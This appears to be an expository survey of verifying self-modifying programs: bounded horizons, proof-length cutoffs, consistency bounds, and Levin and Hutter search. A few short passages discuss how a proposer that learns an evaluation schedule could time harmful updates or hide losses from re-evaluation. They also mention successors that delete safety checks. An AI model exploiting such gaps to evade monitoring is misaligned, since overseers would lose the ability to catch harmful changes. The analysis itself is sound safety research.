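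Dantas and colleagues describe two sources of invariants in ESBMC. One is an automatic analysis that computes the range of values each variable can take, which increased the number of programs proved correct by up to 7%. The other is a language model that generates candidate invariants for loops. The tool uses a candidate only after a solver has confirmed it, so a wrong one wastes time but doesn't make the verifier unsound.

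A tool that uses k-induction still needs a cutoff, since k could otherwise rise forever. But when it reaches the cutoff, it has at least shown that the program is safe up to the last k it checked, whereas a plain proof search that times out gives no such partial result.

### A sound and complete search within a horizon

No always-halting verifier can be both sound and complete for the unlimited score J from the first section. Moser and colleagues show that a horizon removes this obstacle. Their bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals to B and the time for generating each proposal to T_E steps. Given an old program p and a proposal generator, their search works as follows:

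1. Run p on input 0 for at most T steps and record its score.
2. Run the generator for at most T_E steps to obtain the next proposal. If it has not finished by then, skip that proposal.
3. Run the proposal on input 0 for at most T steps. If it scores higher than p, return it and stop.
4. After B proposals, report that there is no improvement.

The search always halts because every part of it has a limit. It returns only programs with a higher bounded score, and it finds one whenever the generator produces one within the limits. With T = 1,000, T_E = 500 and B = 20, it simulates at most 31,000 steps. Without the limit T_E, a faulty generator could run forever without making its first proposal, and the search would never halt.

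The limits can differ from program to program. The search can compute them from the code of p and of the generator, for example to allow longer programs more time, as long as it does so before it starts judging.

The self-referential candidate q from the first section fails here because it cannot finish within T steps. It runs the search on a list that contains q, then outputs 0 if the search picks q and 1 if it does not. Suppose q finished in t steps, with t no greater than T. The search inside q would simulate all t steps of q, which takes at least t steps. But q must also compare the result with its own code and produce an output, so it would need more than t steps, a contradiction. The bounded score of q is therefore 0, and the search correctly passes it over.

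If q keeps running past the horizon, it eventually finds that the search did not pick it and outputs 1, so it is an improvement under the unlimited score. The search still misses q, but this no longer counts as an error under the bounded score, which ignores everything after step T.

When a program interacts with an environment, a verifier may need more than a horizon. Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on the program's computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are exactly computable fractions. The verifier can then go through every possible history and calculate the expected reward exactly. The number of histories grows quickly, with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps giving up to 10²⁰. If the rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no procedure can always tell whether one expected reward is higher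 than another or exactly equal to it. A verifier can still be sound in that case if it accepts only gains that clearly exceed a fixed margin.

### The cost of an exact check

The search above simulates programs step by step, and a cleverer verifier might be able to judge T steps of behaviour much faster from the code. Pérez-Acle proves that this is impossible for a verifier that must be right about every program. Let D be any procedure that takes a program and a number T and always correctly decides whether the program avoids the forbidden operation for T steps. He constructs a program d_T that contains its own code and the number T and does the following:

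1. Run D on d_T with horizon T.
2. If D accepts, perform the forbidden operation.
3. If D rejects, halt without performing it.

Suppose D gives its verdict early enough for d_T to act within the horizon of T steps. If D accepts, d_T performs the forbidden operation within the horizon, and if D rejects, d_T never performs it. Either verdict is wrong, so a D that is always right must take too long for d_T to act in time. D can then correctly accept d_T, because d_T performs the forbidden operation only after the horizon.

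If a program can run D with a slowdown of at most a constant factor c, as on a standard model of a computer with random-access memory, D needs at least about T/c steps. The code of d_T is short because its length grows only with the number of digits in T. A horizon of a billion takes 30 binary digits to write, yet D can need a number of steps proportional to a billion. Therefore, no exact check can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

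On a real machine, a program that uses at most m bits of memory must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps, so if it is safe for that long, it is safe forever. But any exact checker takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ on some program whose length is only proportional to m. The checker must also use more memory than the programs it judges, apart from a fixed allowance. Otherwise, one of those programs could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of its prediction.

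The second consequence is that an exact check made in advance can't, in the worst case, be more than a constant factor faster than running the program in a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if it occurs, and running a program in one for T steps takes time proportional to T. A check that is faster by more than a constant factor on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

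Proof search takes the second option. It can accept the three-line program after a few lines of proof, even if the horizon is a billion steps, but it can time out on d_T. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out fast checks for the programs designers want to admit.

### How often a short horizon misleads

Pérez-Acle ran eight verifiers, each against the program d_T built from its own code, at eight horizons T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that simulated all T steps took T + 1 steps and was right at every horizon, as well as on 40 harmless test cases. The other seven were wrong at every horizon. One simulated only T/2 steps, and its d_T performed the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3. The others simulated √T steps, searched the code for the forbidden operation, judged by the program's length, always accepted, always rejected, or flipped a coin. All the experiments used fixed seeds,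 so their results were repeatable, including the coin flips.

His 2.2 million random programs from the previous section show what happens without an opponent. He drew 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, with three registers and constants from 0 to 7. He labelled a program only if it halted, repeated a state, met the conditions of a proof that it was in a stable cycle, or had code that settled the question, for example because it contained no forbidden operation. He did not treat a timeout as evidence that a program was safe, and he left unresolved programs out of the error rates.

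Among the longest programs, a horizon of 8 steps missed about 30% of the unsafe ones, a horizon of 16 missed 2.9%, and a horizon of 32 missed 0.2%. A horizon of 64 missed only two unsafe programs in the whole sample. The median unsafe program broke the rule between step 2 and step 6, depending on program length. For the shortest programs, 99% of the unsafe ones had broken it by step 3, but for the longest this took until step 21, so a fixed horizon becomes less reliable as programs grow.

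These rates apply to instructions drawn at random. Programs that people or AI systems write could delay a violation much more often, even without intent to deceive, because useful programs often compute for a long time before they act.

Some errors also remain when the horizon is longer. Pérez-Acle tested a confidentiality rule under which a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. The bounded test compares what the two runs have published after T steps. It wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share did not fall as the horizon rose from 64 to 4,096. All 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at the largest horizon published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped. No choice of T resolves these cases, but a proof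 that the two sequences are equal would.

### Accepted updates that make the program worse

The previous section described a single update to a self-modifying program that raised its bounded score but lowered the number of tasks it solved. Moser and colleagues show that this can happen in every round, even with a perfect check of the score.

In this example, there are six tasks, and a program solves a task if it eventually outputs 1 on it. The measured score counts only tasks solved within T steps, while the true score has no time limit. The first program, p₀, solves all six tasks but idles for T + 1 steps on each before it answers. Each update makes one of the slow answers fast and replaces another with a wrong answer.

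| Program | Solved within T | Solved later | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A verifier that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates. In general, 2n tasks allow n such updates, which together raise the measured score from 0 to n and lower the true score from 2n to n. The construction needs no self-reference and no proposer that tries to deceive the verifier. A developer who optimises a program for a timed benchmark could accidentally make the same kind of updates.

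The true score is never below the measured score, because every fast solution also counts towards the true score. This protection is weak, since replacing p₀ with a program that solves one task quickly and gets five wrong raises the measured score from 0 to 1 but cuts the true score from 6 to 1. Safety rules have no such protection, because a program can pass every T-step check and break the rule at the next step.

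The loss doesn't matter if an answer that arrives after T steps is useless, as in a controller that must react within a fixed time. The measured score is then the right one, and p₃ is better than p₀. Drift is a problem when the designers chose T only to make evaluation feasible.

### Re-evaluation with a larger horizon

Moser and colleagues recommend using a fixed horizon for each round and occasionally evaluating with a larger one. Once the larger horizon covers p₀'s idle time, the four programs in the table score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which makes the decline visible.

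This works only if the system has kept its earlier versions. Program p₃ has no slow solutions left, so it scores 3 under both horizons, and evaluating it alone would not show that any had been lost. Comparing only neighbouring versions can also make a large loss look like a series of small ones. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the initial model instead of the previous one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends tracking performance over all updates, together with the resources used. The system can also return to a stored version if a comparison shows a loss.

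Re-evaluating more often catches bad updates sooner but takes more computation. If the system checked after every update, it would reject p₁ at once, but it would need the extra computation for the larger horizon in every round. If it checked after every third update, it would avoid most of that computation, but it would run p₁ and p₂ in the meantime and detect the loss only at p₃. Returning to p₀ would restore the old code, but it can't undo what the worse versions did while they were running.

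The larger horizon, of T′ steps, also cannot reveal the loss of solutions that take more than T′ steps. If designers raise T′ at each re-evaluation, every solution of a stored version will eventually count, because each takes finitely many steps. But designers cannot know in general when T′ is large enough to include them all, because a program that has not yet answered may still do so.

A proposer that learns the schedule could make harmful changes just after a re-evaluation, or confine the losses to tasks that take longer than T′. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow in that case. One possible defence is to reveal less about the evaluations. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly use the same benchmark to choose their updates. Its method strictly limits the feedback that the search for updates receives,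 and the error budget allows for the different sequences of accepted updates that could arise. In the experiments, up to 20.7% of the updates accepted under other methods were not real improvements, compared with 0% under this method.

Their guarantee concerns a different gap, between performance on a fixed set of test tasks and performance on the whole population those tasks represent. If every task has the same time limit, an update can improve the timed score across that population and still lose solutions that arrive after the limit. Restricting feedback makes it harder for a proposer to exploit this gap deliberately, but the updates from p₀ to p₃ need no feedback about the re-evaluations.

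## Proof length and what a given cutoff can reach

When a requirement has no horizon, the verifier must find a proof, and its cutoff determines which proofs it can find. A cutoff that is large enough for one safe successor can be far too small for another, because proof length depends on the sentence being proved, the axioms and whether the proof can reuse earlier results.

### Symbols, lines and computing time

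Designers can set a cutoff in symbols, lines or computing time. A limit on symbols leaves finitely many candidate proofs, but a limit on lines alone leaves infinitely many, because a line can be a formula of any length. Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, note that a proof never has more lines than symbols. Bounding the number of symbols by the number of lines is much harder, especially in a language with function symbols such as + and ×.

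Suppose a system has an axiom stating that every number has some property. A proof that a particular number n has the property takes the same few lines whatever n is, because it only substitutes n into the axiom. The number of symbols in the proof still grows with n, at a rate that depends on how numbers are written. A million takes a million symbols when written as a row of strokes, but seven in decimal. Research on proof length therefore uses a compact notation, usually binary.

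A proof's length also depends on its layout. Later lines in a list can use an earlier line as often as they like, but each line in a tree supports only one other line, so a second use needs a second copy. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, explains that the obvious conversion from list to tree can make a proof exponentially longer. For the standard textbook systems, a cleverer conversion causes only polynomial growth, meaning the new length is at most some fixed power of the old one, such as its square. Translating between the most common proof systems also causes only polynomial growth. This is close enough for most theory, but a designer who sets a cutoff of 1,000 symbols has to specify the system and layout, since a proof of 900 symbols in one system may need 5,000 in another.

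When a cutoff limits computing time, the proofs a search can find depend on the hardware and the search order. The search can find a proof of 10,000 symbols that it happens to try early and miss one of 50 symbols that it would have tried later.

### The cost of trying every proof

An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20⁵⁰ strings of length 50, or about 10⁶⁵. A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need more than 10³⁹ years to get through them all. Faster hardware barely helps, because each additional symbol multiplies the work by 20. A machine a million times faster could raise the cutoff by only four symbols without taking longer.

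Most of these strings are not formulas, and a good search skips them. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast the running time of even the best possible machine must grow with k if it is to decide whether a sentence has a proof of length k. If the time grew only like k or k², he wrote, the machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. They would only have to choose k so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

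Gödel also claimed that the time must grow at least in proportion to k. Buss (1995) proved this for proofs measured in symbols in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. The result leaves an enormous gap between k steps and the roughly 20ᵏ steps of a blind search.

Buss also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the proof. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, up to polynomial differences in time.

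Bounded proof search is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable in a formula so that the whole formula becomes true. An arithmetical sentence can express that such a choice exists, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If it does exist, writing it down and checking it gives a short proof of the sentence. If it doesn't, the sentence is false and a sound system has no proof of it. A fast method for bounded proof search would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, and every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability.

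The result assumes that the input gives k in unary, as a row of k strokes, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. In decimal, a cutoff of one million would add only seven symbols to the input, and just writing out a proof of k symbols would take time exponential in the number of digits in k.

A polynomial-time method that works for every sentence and cutoff exists if and only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a search may still quickly find the proofs for a routine class of program changes.

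### No computable rule for a sufficient cutoff

Designers might accept a slow search if they could at least calculate a cutoff that was high enough. They might hope for a rule such as "for a sentence of n symbols, search all proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols". No computable rule of this kind works for every provable sentence, however generous it is:

1. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
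2. Take any program p, and let φ be the sentence "p eventually halts". Compute f for the length of φ and search all proofs up to that length.
3. If p halts, the record of its run proves φ, so the search finds a proof. If p runs forever, φ is false, so in a sound system the search finds none.
4. The search would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

For each n, some cutoff on proof length is enough to reach every provable sentence of n symbols, because there are only finitely many of them. If we take the shortest proof of each of these sentences, the length of the longest of those proofs is the smallest sufficient cutoff. But as n grows, this cutoff eventually exceeds any computable function that designers might use to predict it.

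A program that runs for a very long time can still have a short proof that it halts. For example, a program that counts down from 10¹⁰⁰ to 0 takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps, but a short proof by induction shows that it halts. The theorem shows that some short sentences have only enormous proofs, but it does not show that the safety claims designers care about are among them.

### Shortening proofs with stored lemmas

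A lemma is an intermediate result that a proof can use repeatedly. Suppose a proof has 20 levels, each level adds 100 symbols, and each level except the last uses the next level's result twice. If each result is proved once and stored as a lemma, the proof has about 2,000 symbols. If each use needs its own copy of the result's proof, the last level appears 2¹⁹ times and the whole proof has about 105 million symbols. A search with a cutoff of 10,000 symbols can reach the first version but not the second.

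The cut rule lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gentzen showed in 1935 that every theorem of pure logic can also be proved without cuts. Cut-free proofs suit automated search because they contain only formulas built from parts of the goal, so the program does not have to invent lemmas. But removing cuts can make a proof extremely long. Pudlák shows that no fixed number of repeated exponentials, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, limits this growth.

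A verifier can keep a library of lemmas and let new proofs cite them by name. This doesn't affect soundness, because the verifier has already checked a proof of each lemma. If the stored proofs have M symbols in total, copying them to the front of a proof that uses the library removes the need for the library, so the library shortens a proof by at most about M symbols.

A lemma library also makes a blind search slower at any given proof length, because each named lemma adds a symbol to the alphabet. With 1,000 lemmas, an alphabet of 20 symbols grows to 1,020. Searching all strings of 21 symbols from the larger alphabet takes less work than searching all strings of 50 from the smaller one, but searching strings of 22 takes more. The library therefore helps a blind search find a 50-symbol proof only if it shortens that proof to 21 symbols or fewer.

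### Shortening proofs with new axioms

New axioms can shorten proofs far more than a library of lemmas can. In 1936 Gödel compared Peano arithmetic, which covers only numbers, with systems that also cover sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. Each system has far shorter proofs of some theorems of the system below it, as Buss describes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of the weaker system has a proof of m lines in the stronger system but no proof of f(m) lines or fewer in the weaker one. Gödel counted lines, but the same holds for symbols.

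Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that a single new axiom is enough. Let T be a proof system with a basic amount of arithmetic, and let A be a sentence that T does not prove. Pudlák gives their short argument:

1. Suppose some computable function f limited the saving, so that every theorem of T with a proof of m symbols in T + A had a proof of at most f(m) symbols in T.
2. Take any sentence φ. T + A proves "A or φ" almost immediately, because A is an axiom. Anyone can calculate the length of this proof.
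3. If T also proves "A or φ", it has a proof within the limit that f gives. Searching up to that limit would therefore settle whether T proves "A or φ".
4. T proves "A or φ" exactly when T with the axiom "not A" proves φ. The search would thus decide which sentences this last system proves. No procedure can do that, because the system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic.

The sentences in this argument are artificial, since each has the new axiom as one of its two alternatives. Pudlák notes that researchers can prove large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial sentences or in very weak systems. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a new axiom would shorten the safety proof of an ordinary compiler optimisation.

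Consistency gives a more explicit example. Let Con(T) be the sentence stating that T has no proof of a contradiction of any length. If Con(T) is added as an axiom, we can prove that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols by substituting n into the general statement, so the length of the proof grows in proportion to the number of digits in n. Without the axiom, the length of the shortest proof in T grows at least as fast as a fixed positive power of n.

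### A larger cutoff or more axioms

If a verifier times out too often, its designers can raise the cutoff or strengthen the axioms. Raising the cutoff uses more computing time but keeps a sound verifier sound, and the verifier can still prove only what follows from its existing axioms. Adding an axiom can also make new sentences provable, but if the axiom is false, the verifier can accept harmful changes. Lowering the cutoff doesn't reliably prevent this, because the proofs of false sentences may be short.

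The risk depends on what the designers already trust. If T proves only true sentences, then T is consistent, so Con(T) is true and adding it keeps the system sound. If T is merely consistent, adding Con(T) can make the system inconsistent. For example, the system from an earlier section, Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Adding the axiom that this system is consistent produces a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, including "this successor is safe" for every successor.

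Some extensions of a theory shorten proofs without adding theorems in the theory's original language. For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes (collections that may be too large to be sets) to standard set theory, but it proves the same sentences about sets. Designers who trust standard set theory on those sentences therefore take no further risk by using the larger system to prove them.

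Pudlák shows how large the saving can be. Let n be a tower of m twos. For m from 1 to 4, n is 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and for m = 5 it has 19,729 digits. Consider the theorem that standard set theory has no proof of a contradiction in n or fewer symbols. Gödel–Bernays set theory can prove this in a number of symbols polynomial in m, while standard set theory needs a number that grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n. A procedure can recover a proof in standard set theory for each such theorem, so in this case a computable function does limit the saving.

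For some true sentences φ, T can also prove "φ has a proof" in far fewer symbols than it needs to prove φ itself. A verifier that accepted the short proof in place of the long one would save time, but it would rely on an additional assumption, reflection, which by Löb's theorem T cannot prove in general.

### A provable sentence beyond the cutoff

The arguments so far show that long proofs exist but don't give an example for a chosen cutoff. AntiBot, a program by Duclaux and colleagues, gives one for every cutoff k. It defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. Let φₖ be the sentence "AntiBot with cutoff k plays D", where D stands for defecting and C for cooperating. As an earlier section showed, φₖ is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. It is still provable, because AntiBot halts after a finite search, and a complete record of its run, including every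 string it rejected, is a proof of φₖ.

The sentence φₖ stays short as the cutoff k grows, because only the numeral for k changes. Raising the cutoff from one thousand to one billion adds six decimal digits to the sentence and makes its shortest proof longer than a billion symbols. A verifier with a higher cutoff K may prove φₖ, but it cannot prove the corresponding sentence for K.

An older form of this construction in logic is a sentence that expresses "I have no proof of length at most n". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes how researchers use it to study finite versions of Gödel's second theorem. AntiBot is a program version of this sentence, and its action depends on the proof search.

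### Certificates of failed searches

If a search for a proof of φ with cutoff k fails, a certificate of the failure is a proof of ¬□ₖ φ, which means that φ has no proof of at most k symbols. Any proof that AntiBot plays D needs more than k symbols, and a certificate that AntiBot's search failed can be turned into such a proof by adding a few lines. The certificate must therefore have nearly k symbols or more.

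A cutoff on proof search can make a verifier reject a harmless program. Suppose a proposed successor runs a search with cutoff k and deletes its safety checks only if the search succeeds. If the search is bound to fail, the successor keeps its checks. To prove this, the verifier may need to prove that the search fails, and with the same cutoff k it can time out before finding a proof. Running the search would give the answer, but the verifier needs a proof.

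The proof is longer, but the computation does not necessarily take more time. A blind search through all strings of k symbols takes time exponential in k, and the complete record of the search is also exponentially long. A certificate that covers all the strings together can be much shorter than that record and still be longer than k symbols.

Some failures have certificates of this kind. If a sentence φ has a short refutation, any short proof of φ would combine with it into a short proof of a contradiction. Showing that the system has no short proof of a contradiction therefore shows that φ has no short proof. This argument does not apply to sentences without a refutation.

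Bounded provability is NP-complete, so if every failed search had a polynomial-length certificate that no proof exists within the length bound, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too. For example, every unsolvable puzzle with n true-or-false choices would have a short proof that no combination of choices works. Complexity theorists generally doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

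### How long a proof of Con(n) must be

For a consistent system T, the sentence Con(n) states that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Unlike Con(T), it covers only finitely many proofs, so T can prove it by checking every candidate. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has a much shorter proof, of length polynomial in n. He had shown that every proof of Con(n) in T has length at least n^ε for some positive ε that depends on T.

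AntiBot illustrates the idea behind this lower bound. Suppose T had a proof of at most n symbols that AntiBot with cutoff n plays D. AntiBot would find this proof and play C, and T could prove this by checking the proof. T would then prove a contradiction, that AntiBot plays both C and D, in at most g(n) symbols for some polynomial g.

This reasoning takes few symbols to write in T, so T has a short proof that Con(g(n)) implies that AntiBot plays D. But every proof that AntiBot plays D has more than n symbols, so any proof of Con(g(n)) must have at least almost n symbols. If g(n) were n³, a proof of Con(n³) would need at least about n symbols, and ε would be about 1/3.

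The lower bound also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved that Con(n) holds for all n, it could prove each case by substitution, in a number of symbols proportional to the number of digits in n. As *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out, this number would be less than the required n^ε for large enough n.

In *On the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements in First Order Theories* (1986), Pudlák answered Friedman's question with a polynomial upper bound. His method uses partial definitions of truth to avoid listing the candidate proofs. A consistent system with enough arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though by Tarski's theorem it cannot do so for all its own sentences. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so T can prove that the axioms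 among them are true and that the rules preserve truth. T then proves, for lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, that proofs of that length contain only true lines. Since 0 = 1 is not true, none of these proofs ends with it.

The known bounds depend on the axioms and on the rules of proof:

| System used for the proof | Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) |
|---|---|
| T, consistent and with enough arithmetic | At least n^ε |
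| T with finitely many axioms and the ability to code sequences | At most polynomial in n |
| Peano arithmetic or standard set theory | At most polynomial in n |
| T with finitely many axioms, the ability to code sequences and a naming rule | At least proportional to n/(log n)², at most proportional to n |
| T + Con(T), proving Con(n) for T | Proportional to log n |

The naming rule lets a proof go from "some x has property φ" to "c has property φ", where c is a new name. The proof can refer to c without repeating its description. Pudlák states the linear upper bound for finitely axiomatised systems with this rule. Buss reports that, when length is counted in lines instead of symbols, T can also rule out every contradiction of up to n lines with a proof polynomial in n, even though those lines can be of any length.

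Pudlák remarks that a system's proof of its own consistency gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts the system. It would be more useful to check a stronger system before adopting it. Pudlák conjectures that if a system T proves the consistency of S, then S has no proofs of length polynomial in n that T contains no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Proving even a weaker form of this conjecture would show that P ≠ NP.

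Some extensions are easier to check. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of this kind for a slightly stronger system, which adds a weakened form of consistency as an axiom.

Long proofs would limit the practical value of such checks. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a hypothetical reader who accepts only a weak system and wants to know whether searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is pointless. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any proof she accepts excludes only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so a proof of a billion symbols would give her no assurance about contradictions of that length.

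### The bounded consistency problem

Duclaux and colleagues need a sharper bound than "polynomial" because, in some of their games, one program succeeds only if it can prove within k symbols that another program's search with cutoff k has failed. They show that, for large k, such a proof would give a proof of Con(n), where n is k minus a term of order log k. The proof of Con(n) would have at most k plus a term of order (log k)² symbols.

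They therefore ask whether their proof system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem and say that, to their knowledge, it is open. The system does prove Con(n) for each n, since it is sound and each case needs only a finite check.

The known upper bounds do not settle whether little more than a million symbols are enough when n is a million. Their system consists of Peano arithmetic and an axiom about the two actions, and they count the symbols in every node of a tree-shaped proof. Pudlák's polynomial bound covers Peano arithmetic, and it should remain polynomial with the extra axiom and tree-shaped proofs. But a polynomial bound could be n², which allows 10¹² symbols. The linear bound in the table requires finitely many axioms, whereas Peano arithmetic has infinitely many, including an induction axiom for each formula. Even a linear bound could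 allow 10n symbols, or ten million.

The lower bound n^ε does not rule out a proof of about n symbols either. If ε were 1/2, a proof for n = 1,000,000 would need at least 1,000 symbols. AntiBot's behavior does not settle the question, because the short argument that it plays D uses Con(g(k)), and g(k) may be much larger than k. Until someone finds a sharper bound, the outcomes of those games remain conditional on whether such a short proof exists.

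## Dividing the time among candidate proofs

No computable rule gives a long enough time limit for every provable sentence, so a self-modifying program cannot always calculate in advance how long to search. It can start with a short limit and raise it after each timeout. It also has to divide its time among many ways of finding a proof, and between the search and its ordinary work.

### Doubling the time limit

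The simplest scheme runs the search for 1 step, then restarts it with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the search needs N steps to reach a proof. The first sufficient limit is less than 2N, because the previous limit, half as large, was too small. The earlier limits add up to less than this one, so the total work is less than 4N.

If the search needs N = 1,000 steps, the runs with limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 fail, using 1,023 steps. The run with a limit of 1,024 succeeds after 1,000 steps, for a total of 2,023. The total is largest relative to N when N is just above a power of two. If N is 1,025, the failed runs use 2,047 steps and the successful one uses 1,025, for a total of 3,072. The total stays below 3N if the last run stops as soon as it finds the proof.

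The bound of 4N matters to designers who reserve the full limit for every run. They would reserve 4,095 steps for the search that needs 1,025. Multiplying the limit by r each time keeps the total reserved time below r²/(r − 1) times N. This bound is smallest at r = 2, and tripling the limit raises it to 4.5N.

A program with enough memory can avoid repeating work by storing each unfinished search and resuming it later. Restarting needs less storage, which matters when the program alternates among thousands of searches.

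If the program keeps its old code after each timeout, the verifier stays sound no matter how many times the limit doubles. But if no proof exists, the doubling never ends. The program therefore needs to either limit the total search time or give the search a fixed share of its time and spend the rest on ordinary work.

Doubling works well for a limit on computing time, but a blind search should raise its limit on proof length one symbol at a time, because going from 32 symbols to 64 squares the number of strings. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, trying all the shorter strings adds only about 5% to the work.

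### Levin search

A program may have many methods for finding proofs and no way to tell which will work. Some may run forever. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to run all possible methods at once and give the shorter ones more time. A method written as a program of l bits receives a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, as Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

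The shares must not add up to more than 1, and they never do if no program's code is the beginning of another's. For example, programs with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time.

If a program of l bits finds and checks a solution in N steps, Levin search finds one after at most about 2ˡ × N steps. For a 20-bit program that needs a million steps, this bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁶, or about 10¹² steps, which take about 17 minutes on a computer that carries out a billion steps per second. For a 40-bit program that also needs a million steps, the bound is about 35 years on the same computer.

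Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes Levin search as a doubling schedule. P(q) is the share of program q:

1. Set the total budget B to 1 step.
2. Run each program q for up to P(q) × B steps and check its output.
3. If no output is a correct solution, double B and go back to step 2.

In the 20-bit example, the search succeeds when B reaches 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹², and all rounds together use at most twice that.

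The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If some program solves problems of size n in f(n) steps, Levin search solves them in at most a constant multiple of f(n) steps, written O(f(n)), even if nobody knows the program. Computer scientists call this asymptotic optimality. The O(f(n)) notation omits the constant, however large it is.

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe an even simpler variant that allocates time by each program's number instead of its length. Program 1 receives every second step, program 2 every second step of those that remain, and so on, which gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program j therefore runs about 2ʲ times slower than it would alone. Hutter points out that the length-based search is itself one of the numbered programs. The simple variant is thus slower by at most a constant factor, although that factor is large in practice.

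Levin search can look for proofs by running programs that print them and passing the output to the proof checker. This helps most with long, regular proofs. For example, a loop of a few hundred bits might print a 50,000-symbol proof that goes through 1,000 similar cases, which a blind search over strings could not feasibly find. Finding the loop from scratch would still take far too long, since there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 300 bits. The search becomes practical only if the programming language can express the useful methods in very few bits.

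Levin search also needs a quick way to check each solution, which exists for proofs but not for many other outputs. For example, testing whether a program will earn the most reward over a robot's lifetime would use up that lifetime.

### Hutter's algorithm: searching for proofs during the computation

Hutter's algorithm handles problems whose answers are hard to check. It receives a program p\* that correctly computes some function, perhaps very slowly, and an input x. Its task is to compute p\*(x) as fast as possible. It looks for proofs that other programs compute the same function, so it does not need to check their answers. Three processes run side by side:

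- **Proof search (10% of the time).** It goes through all proofs in order of length. Whenever one shows that a program p computes the same function as p\* within t(x) steps on every input x, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
- **Time bounds (10%).** It calculates t(x) for the actual input x, for all listed pairs at once. Each pair gets a share that depends on its length, as in Levin search. The process records which program has the lowest bound so far.
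- **Execution (80%).** It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program whenever one has appeared. The algorithm stops when one of these runs produces an answer.

Let p be any program that has such a proof, with time bound t_p. Hutter proves that the whole algorithm takes at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

steps, where time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound itself. The constants depend on p but not on the input:

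- d_p = 40 · 2^(length of p + length of t_p)
- c_p = 40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1) · O((length of the proof)²)

Because of the doubling, the execution process needs at most four times t_p(x) steps once the algorithm has found p. It receives 80% of the time, so the elapsed time is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). Giving execution a larger share brings this factor arbitrarily close to 4 but increases the constants. Hutter could not reduce the factor below 4, although Schmidhuber's descriptions of the algorithm give a factor just above 1.

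The constant c_p is the time needed to find the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it exceeds 10³⁰² steps. If the program and its time bound total 100 bits, d_p is about 5 × 10³¹. Hutter calls the bounds on both constants "tremendous".

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's method takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method that takes a multiple of n² log n steps existed. If one does, and has a proof of correctness and speed, Hutter's algorithm already runs within five times that method's time bound on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method. Those matrices would be larger than any that people will ever multiply. Hutter notes that even Strassen's method was too slow in practice for the sizes people used.

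The proof search does not depend on the input, so a program that solves many instances can store its progress and incur c_p only once. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also uses the idea of searching proofs instead of programs.

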